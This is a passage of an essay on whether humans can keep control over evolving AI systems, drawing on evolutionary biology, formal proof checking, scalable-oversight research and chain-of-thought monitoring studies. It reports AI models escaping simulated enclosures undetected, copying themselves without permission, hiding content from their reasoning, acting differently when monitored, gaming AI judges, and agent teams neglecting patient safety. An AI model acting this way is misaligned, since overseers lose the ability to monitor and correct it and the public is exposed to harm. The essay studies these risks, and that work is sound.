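The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in the same journal in July 2026 with a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. In the longer essay it condenses, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he agrees that blind evolution of AI in the wild would be dangerous, but denies that it is close. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich had argued earlier that evolution makes AI selfish only under certain selection pressures, and that much depends on who controls reproduction. At present, companies, customers and regulators all favour systems that are obedient and helpful, sometimes to the point of flattery.

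The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that improves AI coding agents. The system picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to produce an altered version, and tests that version on programming tasks. The altered agents also become better at altering code. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, and that success on them largely determines which agents have offspring. Boudry is right about the selection, but the system produces the variation itself, so people control only part of the process.

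Müller and colleagues also object that control is already scattered. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, whose internal numbers the developer has published. Some users may prefer versions that evade filters or help with attacks, even if the original company selected for docility. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops and dogs without any central plan, and thinks the users are less likely to produce one selfish type because they want different things.

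This is a good reply for traits on which breeders disagree, but it is weaker for those on which they agree. Nearly every operator wants an agent that keeps working despite attempts to block it. Boudry attributes the resulting harm to human intentions, not to blind evolution. That is the correct cause, but people trying to stop a harmful system face much the same difficulty whether a criminal bred it or it evolved without a breeder.

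Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, observe that people usually assume domestic species are those under human control, but that such species arose from a wider range of relationships. If a species can become domestic without people controlling its breeding, its tameness does not show that people control it.

### Breeding for intelligence

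Farmers can select cows for milk without making them harder to control. Müller and colleagues argue that AI is different because developers select for intelligence, and intelligence helps a system escape control. Boudry answers that programmers have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control. He argues that ability does not create a wish to dominate, which would have to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

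The chess example offers less reassurance about AI agents. Skill at chess doesn't help a program copy itself or persuade anyone, but the skills that make an agent useful, such as writing code and operating computers, could also help it get round a restriction. A fault in the agent's goals could therefore do more damage, although these skills don't give it a reason to get round the restriction.

Breeders can still select for two traits that conflict. Suppose a developer keeps the 10% of candidate systems that score highest on ability. Their average ability is about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean for all candidates. If ability and controllability have a correlation of −0.2, they are also about 0.35 standard deviations less controllable than average. If the developer instead chooses the top 10% by giving both traits equal weight, each trait improves by about 1.1 standard deviations.

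In this example, the conflict reduces the gain in ability by more than a third but doesn't make the systems less controllable. Competition could lead a company to reject that tradeoff. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes developers can measure controllability accurately.

### What a breeder can see

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. A fault that appears once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of going undetected in 10,000 tests, yet it would appear about 100 times a day in a system used ten million times daily.

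Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that selecting AI systems by their behaviour, without understanding how they work, carries some risk. But he points out that dog breeders did much the same for thousands of years, choosing animals by appearance and behaviour while knowing nothing about genetics. However, a breeder who misjudged a dog had only one bad dog at first and could notice the mistake before it had many descendants, whereas a developer can distribute a misjudged model to millions of users at once.

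They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that training can produce deception, which could give AI systems leverage over people. Boudry replies that language models trained on human writing only produce text that looks deceptive, just as they might write a declaration of love in a romance. Moths whose false eyespots fool predators leave more offspring, but a deployed model gains no such reproductive advantage by misleading a user.

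Boudry's distinction is useful but does not remove the danger. Developers choose among versions of a model, and a version that hides a fault from them may be more likely to be released. Boudry notes that companies retrain models that behave deceptively, and cites evidence that newer models do better on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Better test scores alone can't establish whether models have become more honest or selection has favoured faults that the tests miss.

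### What happens if some AI escapes

Boudry thinks that some self-copying AI will probably escape eventually, through accident or malice, and be very hard to eliminate. But Boudry expects a lasting contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems hunting the others. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Boudry admits that humans exterminated many large animals, but answers that escaped AI would have to compete with well-behaved AI as well as less intelligent opponents.

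The record of parasites and hosts omits extinct species, and even a species that has survived, the Tasmanian devil, lost most of its population to a transmissible cancer. Boudry's defence also relies on the friendly AI systems staying under control, so it cannot replace ways to control them.

One reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they inherit traits that people once selected. Escaped AI might likewise keep much of its early training. But as with the red bacteria, a trait that people no longer select for is most likely to last if losing it brings no advantage.

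Despite these differences, both sides would ban the release of self-copying AI agents. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective action against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replies that precaution can itself do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But Boudry is open to a narrower principle for catastrophic risks. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how near the danger is and how much other AI development to restrict.

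### The present division of control

By late 2026 AI systems could already do some of what an ecosystem scenario requires. Müller and colleagues cite 2025 research in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, and 2026 research in which models did so without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. The copies would evolve only if they kept running, made further copies, and differed in inherited ways that affected their success.

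Boudry's statement that AI has been under "total domestication" for its entire history therefore describes the origin of models more accurately than their abilities. Developers still create the models and supply most of the computers they run on. An escaped copy would need to steal, earn or be given enough computing power to keep running, and its owner or an internet provider might shut it down.

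People also control some parts of AI development more than others. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, people set the rule that determines which systems succeed, while the systems determine what their descendants are like. People could keep control over selection while gradually losing much of their control over design. They could also keep the right to approve each new model but rely on AI to write the tests and interpret the results, so their decisions would be only as good as the information the AI gave them.

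Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would cover both a model and the whole system around it. One natural measure would be the average number of lasting copies that each copy produces without a human decision. If that average were above one, the population could grow by itself, as an epidemic does when each patient infects more than one other person. Even with a low average, a rare variant could spread well, like the single resistant copy in the earlier calculation.

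Controlling copying might not be enough. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to show that selection can change a population whose members never reproduce. The paper concerns the origin of life, but a population of AI systems could change in a similar way. If a government shut down the AI services that few people would miss and kept those that hospitals or banks relied on, the remaining services would on average be harder to switch off, even if nobody had copied any of them. Controlling selection therefore requires the practical ability to retire systems that people have come to need.

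### People as breeders instead of parts

The biological cases illustrate why control over reproduction matters. Nuclear genes constrain mitochondria, and honeybee workers constrain larvae, by controlling their reproduction. The tumour in Tasmanian devils escaped such control. An AI system that could obtain its own computing power and copy itself would be similarly independent.

The comparison fails where it treats people as parts of the AI. A body can't reproduce without copying its cells' genes, but AI can multiply without copying anything of the people who made it, so its success doesn't automatically benefit them. Unless something like Rainey's union of person and device comes about, people are more like the experimenters than the bacteria, because they have no descendants in the population and depend on being able to choose which systems are copied.

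Designers are outside the population of AI systems, so unlike natural selection, they can rule out some dangerous systems before anyone builds them and decide what to select for. *Instrumental succession* criticises much speculation about AI for assuming that advanced systems will behave like organisms. Evolution shaped human goals to serve reproduction, whereas engineers design AI systems. An AI system therefore need not start with an animal's drive to survive, though it also lacks the attachment to relatives that evolution gave many animals.

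Foresight helps only if the people who have it can act together. Rainey's experimenters applied one rule to all 60 wells, while AI developers compete and set their own rules. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe could therefore lead companies to let AI choose and test their next models, even if they would all prefer to keep people in control of selection.

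## Human overseers and more capable AI: noticing, checking and correcting

Control over copying protects people only if they can tell which AI systems are worth copying. Genes solve a similar problem by a process that requires no understanding. The fruit fly suppressor *Nmy* silences the distorter *Dox* because their RNA sequences match, and it would work just as well if *Dox* harmed sperm in a far more complicated way. But human checks, such as reviewing a business plan or a scientific paper, usually require the reviewer to follow the reasoning, which gets harder as the author becomes more capable than the reviewer.

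Whether human oversight can keep up therefore depends on whether people can detect a fault, whether checking prevents enough harm to justify the resources it takes, and whether people can act in time.

### Checking a proof without understanding it

Mathematics offers the best case for weak overseers. A machine-checked proof spells out every step, and a small program called a kernel tests whether each one follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes the proof checker of that name, which he created. Other programs can check the same proofs independently of its kernel. Checking a proof this way doesn't require understanding the idea behind it. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of a theorem whose proof still left him with small doubts. De Moura recounts that the team that did it verified and simplified the proof without fully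 understanding it.

The author's ability then hardly matters. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that an AI can write nonsense harmlessly, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. A more capable prover will find proofs that a weaker one can't, but it has no better chance of getting a false step accepted unless the kernel itself has a fault. (Lean's kernel did have one, which is a good reason to use independent checkers as well.)

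Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, and experts needed months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude, working largely alone, wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, which would take a person about 150 days to read at one line per second without sleeping. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard checked it by computer without reading it, but he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores because his own ran out of memory.

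In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Lean's proof-checking kernel catches the kind of sign error that a tired referee misses.

The method also works for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that one proof, for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, was about 600,000 lines long. People don't need to review the proof by hand, which would be impossible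 at that length. The work took a few weeks, whereas such projects used to take experts years.

A suppressor gene spreads only if it does less harm than the distorter it silences. Proof checking meets the equivalent condition for oversight better than almost any other method, because the AI does most of the work by finding the proof, and the overseer needs only computing time to check it. Even before AI, no mathematician could personally check every result they relied on, a problem that Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck".

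### Someone must state the right claim

A kernel can check whether a proof establishes a claim, but not whether the claim is the one people care about. Xena gives a two-line statement in Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A claim that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because the kernel would accept its proof.

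Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that does not state the manuscript's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One manuscript concerns a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena knows of no reason to expect a mismatch in the rest, and people who understand the mathematics can check.

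An AI system has produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. To be sure that the formal statement matches the theorem, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have read them carefully.

For the software libraries, the claims came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover any input under 64 megabytes, in a simplified model of one kind of computer. They don't rule out other bugs, so a library that meets the standard could still return wrong answers or reveal a password.

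Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to deciding what to prove and how to model the system. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Keles is optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system has been verified, because verified systems still have bugs.

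For much of what people want from AI, nobody can write a formal claim to check. "This company strategy won't harm the town", for example, has no formal statement, and its truth depends on the world outside the computer. Computer scientists have found ways for a weak verifier to check a powerful, untrusted prover. But *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) points out that some of the most powerful results fail when the computation consults an outside source whose workings the verifier can't inspect, and that in general no efficient check exists then. Human judgement and experimental results are plausibly such sources.

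Human overseers have to describe what counts as success, whereas selection acts on how many copies a gene leaves, which needs no such description. If the overseers' description is poor, an AI system that meets it exactly will still pass every check based on it.

### Weaker judges of stronger systems

Where no formal claim is available, somebody has to judge. AI researchers call the problem of supervising systems more capable than the supervisor scalable oversight. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success changes with the gap in ability. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent, and rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's score in a game is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

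1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An opponent 400 points stronger at the game therefore wins ten times out of eleven. But skill at a game does not rise one for one with general ability, so Engels and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each role in each game. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
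|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right one of two opposing answers | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find one hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a role-played story | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right half the time by guessing at random, so its much higher success rate is not directly comparable with those of the other games. In every game, success generally fell further as the capability gap between the overseer and the AI grew.

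These estimates already include help from intermediate systems. A trusted weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks an even stronger one, and so on up to the target. The table below applies the formula to a gap of 400 points, assuming performance in both roles improves equally with general ability.

| Number of steps | Neither role has an advantage | Overseer has a 400-point advantage |
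|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

When oversight passes through intermediate systems, each step is easier than overseeing the most capable system directly, but every step has to succeed. Intermediate systems therefore help only when the oversight game already favours the overseer, and even then using too many makes oversight worse. Proof checking is the extreme case of such a game. Engels and colleagues compare saturated tasks to tic-tac-toe, in which two perfect players always draw, whatever their other abilities. A correct proof-checking kernel is likewise perfect at its task.

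The percentages are not reliable forecasts, because the games were simple, the models dated from 2025 or earlier, and the models misbehaved because the researchers told them to. The general relation is more credible than any figure in the table, and it agrees with a 2024 finding, cited in *The Oversight Game* (2025), that weak models could judge strong ones in some conditions but not when the gap between them became too large.

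A safeguard with a 90% chance of holding against each new generation of AI would not be durable if one defeat were permanent, because the risk repeats with every generation. The chance that people are still in control would fall below half after seven generations, or a little over two years if each generation lasted four months.

More recent research suggests that a monitor's performance depends on more than its ability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors on a task in which the best possible performance was known. They fell short of it by 30 to 49 percentage points, and the more capable models did not clearly do better, though nine models are too few to reveal a small effect. A program of about 20 lines achieved the best possible result. With a procedure to follow, seven of the models improved their average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. The monitors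 had mostly lacked an instruction about what to compare. This is encouraging for human overseers, because a simple check of the right things can outperform a capable monitor that lacks that instruction.

How people receive advice also affects how accurately they judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges relied either on a single AI adviser or on a debate between two. When the single adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than with a debate. Most people who use an AI system have one adviser and no opponent to point out what it left out.

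Even a reliable judge may be too slow or too expensive. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to check a change to a program, and AI agents make 1,000 changes a day, a company needs about 42 full-time reviewers, and twice as many if the agents work twice as fast. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the oversight a process needs from the oversight it gets, and warns that organisations may skip checks they could perform because of the cost or delay. A company may also skip checks that are well worth their cost to society, because it pays for the reviewers while the harm from a missed fault falls on the public.

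### Reasoning that people can no longer read

Overseers of AI are lucky that many systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, because a person or another program can read this text for signs of trouble. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a promising but imperfect opportunity that might be fragile. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) repeats their view that the opportunity arose by luck and was not inevitable, and lists several ways ordinary training choices could end it.

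Humans' ability to monitor AI systems seems to be weakening already. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on new models before their release. Many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are declining, some faster than the institute had expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests had solved only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at keeping particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over very long texts. AISI has no figures on how often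 this happens in normal use.

The institute also told models to escape from simulated enclosures while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest enclosure, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

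OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what makes models' reasoning harder to monitor. Models that predict text better after their initial training can also solve harder problems without visible reasoning, and some design changes have the same effect. Later stages of training can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. These measures are imperfect, but the researchers conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their visible reasoning. If so, this kind of monitoring will weaken as a result of the progress developers are paying for, even if nobody intends it.

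*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for reading a system's reasoning to work as a check. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the rest, all five would hold together only 59% of the time.

Honeybee workers can't police each other's egg-laying if they can't tell a rebel worker's eggs from the queen's, no matter how many workers there are. People may come to depend on AI while in the same position, with plenty of staff and full access to the system but too little usable information.

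### Can AI systems police one another?

People could use other AI systems to do the policing, since these are fast, numerous and better than people at reading AI output. Developers already do this, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to have one advanced AI agent monitor another. The hope is that this would work like Leigh's parliament of genes, in which a majority suppresses a selfish few.

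Genes have an advantage that copies of an AI model lack, because a suppressor can arise at any of thousands of different places in the genome, and one is enough. If ten monitors each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss only one fault in ten billion. But if all ten miss, say, the same 2% of faults for the same reason, they will together miss at least 2%, and adding a thousand more monitors of the same kind will not lower that figure.

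Copies of one model resemble the cells of a body that grew from a faulty egg, which all carry the same mutation, more than they resemble the genes in a genome. Natural selection eventually removes such a body. If an AI model were faulty, people would have to notice the fault while every monitor built from that model reported no problems.

Using models from different developers should help, and some evidence supports this. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on a multiple-choice knowledge test, a same-sized checker from a different model family detected errors as well as a much stronger checker, but a stronger checker did better on open-ended questions. Different families still share some weaknesses, perhaps because they learn from much the same text. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained to satisfy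 an AI judge on arithmetic problems passed more and more often without becoming more accurate. Judges from other families also accepted their wrong answers.

A group of AI systems may not behave well even when each one does alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for the program to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each, and the others cost $500 each, so the average would be at least $1,445.

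The agents had to choose, and teams chose to save money more often than single agents did. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and about 1 and 5 points for the weakest two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent running the same model, or from the team's behaviour on a different task.

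Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, discover that it would harm patients, or fix it if they did discover this. These three behaviours statistically explained 84% of the gap. The same behaviours appeared on the news task but explained less of the gap there.

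Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for dangers. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably help on the sepsis task either. The most reliable remedy combined written safety requirements with one agent who was responsible for safety and had the authority to change anyone's work.

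That is a serious difficulty for the parliament of genes as a model for AI, and the remedy resembles a human safety inspector more than anything in a genome. A suppressor gene spreads because its carriers do better, so nobody has to assign it the task. The agents had no comparable stake in the patients, and the well-behaved majority left the harm in place because it lay outside their instructions.

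The study covers only one company's models, and none of the agents was trying to do harm. It shows that good agents may neglect to police each other, and the research on shared errors shows that they may also be unable to. Giving a safety lead clear authority can end the neglect, but a lead built on the same model as the team still misses the errors that the team misses.

### The baby and its mother

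In 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He suggested that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts.

Babies influence their mothers, for instance by crying to get them out of bed at night. But the biologist Robert Trivers showed in a 1974 paper on parent–offspring conflict that selection favours different behaviour in mother and child. A mother is equally related to all her children (0.5), so selection favours mothers who give a child more care as long as this helps that child more than it harms her other children. A child is fully related to itself (1) but only half related to a full sibling, so selection favours children who demand more care until the harm to their full siblings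 is twice the benefit to themselves.

Suppose another month of nursing raises a baby's prospects by 3 units and lowers those of a future full sibling by 4. Selection on the mother favours weaning, because 3 is less than 4, but selection on the baby favours more nursing, because the sibling's loss counts only half as much, or 2. If the sibling lost 7, that would count as 3.5, and selection on both mother and baby would favour weaning.

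Trivers observed that an infant can't take milk by force and has to rely on signals such as crying. The signals work because mothers who ignored hungry babies left fewer descendants, so the tendency to ignore them became rare. Selection shaped mothers to respond, partly through hormones that attach them to their young. A baby's power over its mother therefore depends on her evolutionary history, and it has limits, since people have sometimes neglected or killed infants they could not support.

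AI has no such history, so its designers would have to give it the care that makes a baby's crying effective. Hinton's example is best read as a goal for them. It shows that a more capable agent can reliably serve a less capable one, but not that the less capable one can bring this about.

The goal is harder to reach for two further reasons. A mother has to care for a helpless child for only some years, during which the gap between them shrinks, whereas the gap between people and AI is likely to grow. Caring for someone also doesn't mean obeying them, and a good mother takes the scissors away however loudly her child objects. An AI with the same attitude might serve people's interests well and still overrule them, which would give them representation with very little upward constraint. Some people may find that acceptable, but they would depend on the AI's idea of what is good for them and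 would not control it as the baby is supposed to control its mother.

### Foresight on both sides

A distorter gene can't anticipate a suppressor and can escape one only by chance, after which its descendants spread. An AI system can read about the methods people use to supervise AI, and may work out when people are using them. AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored. None of the biological cases involves an agent that adjusts its behaviour to a check before the check has affected it.

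Tests provide weaker evidence when models can recognise them. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate models have a dangerous fault, and a test exposes nine of them. Of the 91 models that pass, one is faulty, or about 1%. If the faulty models can usually recognise the test and behave well during it, it might expose only one. Nine of the 99 models that pass would then be faulty, or about 9%, which is barely lower than the 10% before testing. The developer would see only that 99 of the 100 models had passed.

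Overseers also have abilities that no gene or worker bee has. They can run an AI system before anyone depends on it, copy it, and put it in the same situation many times. They can also return it to an earlier point and ask again, which a person can't do when negotiating with another person. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* makes this control over the prover's execution central to its approach, because most earlier theory assumed that the verifier could only question the prover.

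People can also act before any harm occurs, whereas in the genome a suppressor comes only after the distorter. A government can forbid a dangerous design that nobody has built yet. Before seeing any test results, a developer can decide which ones would stop a release, when less money depends on the decision.

The visibility of AI reasoning is a good candidate for such rules, because the choices that reduce it come early in a model's development. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes an indicator for each of its five conditions, so that outsiders could see which one failed first. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, takes the stronger position that AI must not become more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. That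 could mean refusing a more powerful design because nobody could follow what it was doing, a choice that genes have no way to make.

Planning can also reduce how often people need to intervene. *The Oversight Game* models a person and an AI agent who each decide when the person should step in, and proves that keeping interventions to a minimum is compatible with safety if their interests are related in certain ways. Real systems may not meet those conditions, and a system that had learned to appear cooperative would be hard to distinguish from one that met them.

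AI systems can read the published rules that govern them, so a check is more secure if it still works when the system knows how it operates. Lean's kernel, which checks formal proofs, meets this standard as long as it has no faults, because only a valid proof will pass. Monitoring a system's written reasoning is less secure, because it depends on the system continuing to write down things it has reason to omit or could just as easily omit. Overseers who expect to face more capable systems have reason to move as many decisions as they can to checks like Lean's kernel, and to be cautious about giving AI tasks that no such check covers.

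A system also can't use foresight to get round a decision not to build or release it, because nobody is running the system. But the decision gives up whatever good the system would have done, and it binds only developers who agree to it or whom a government can compel.
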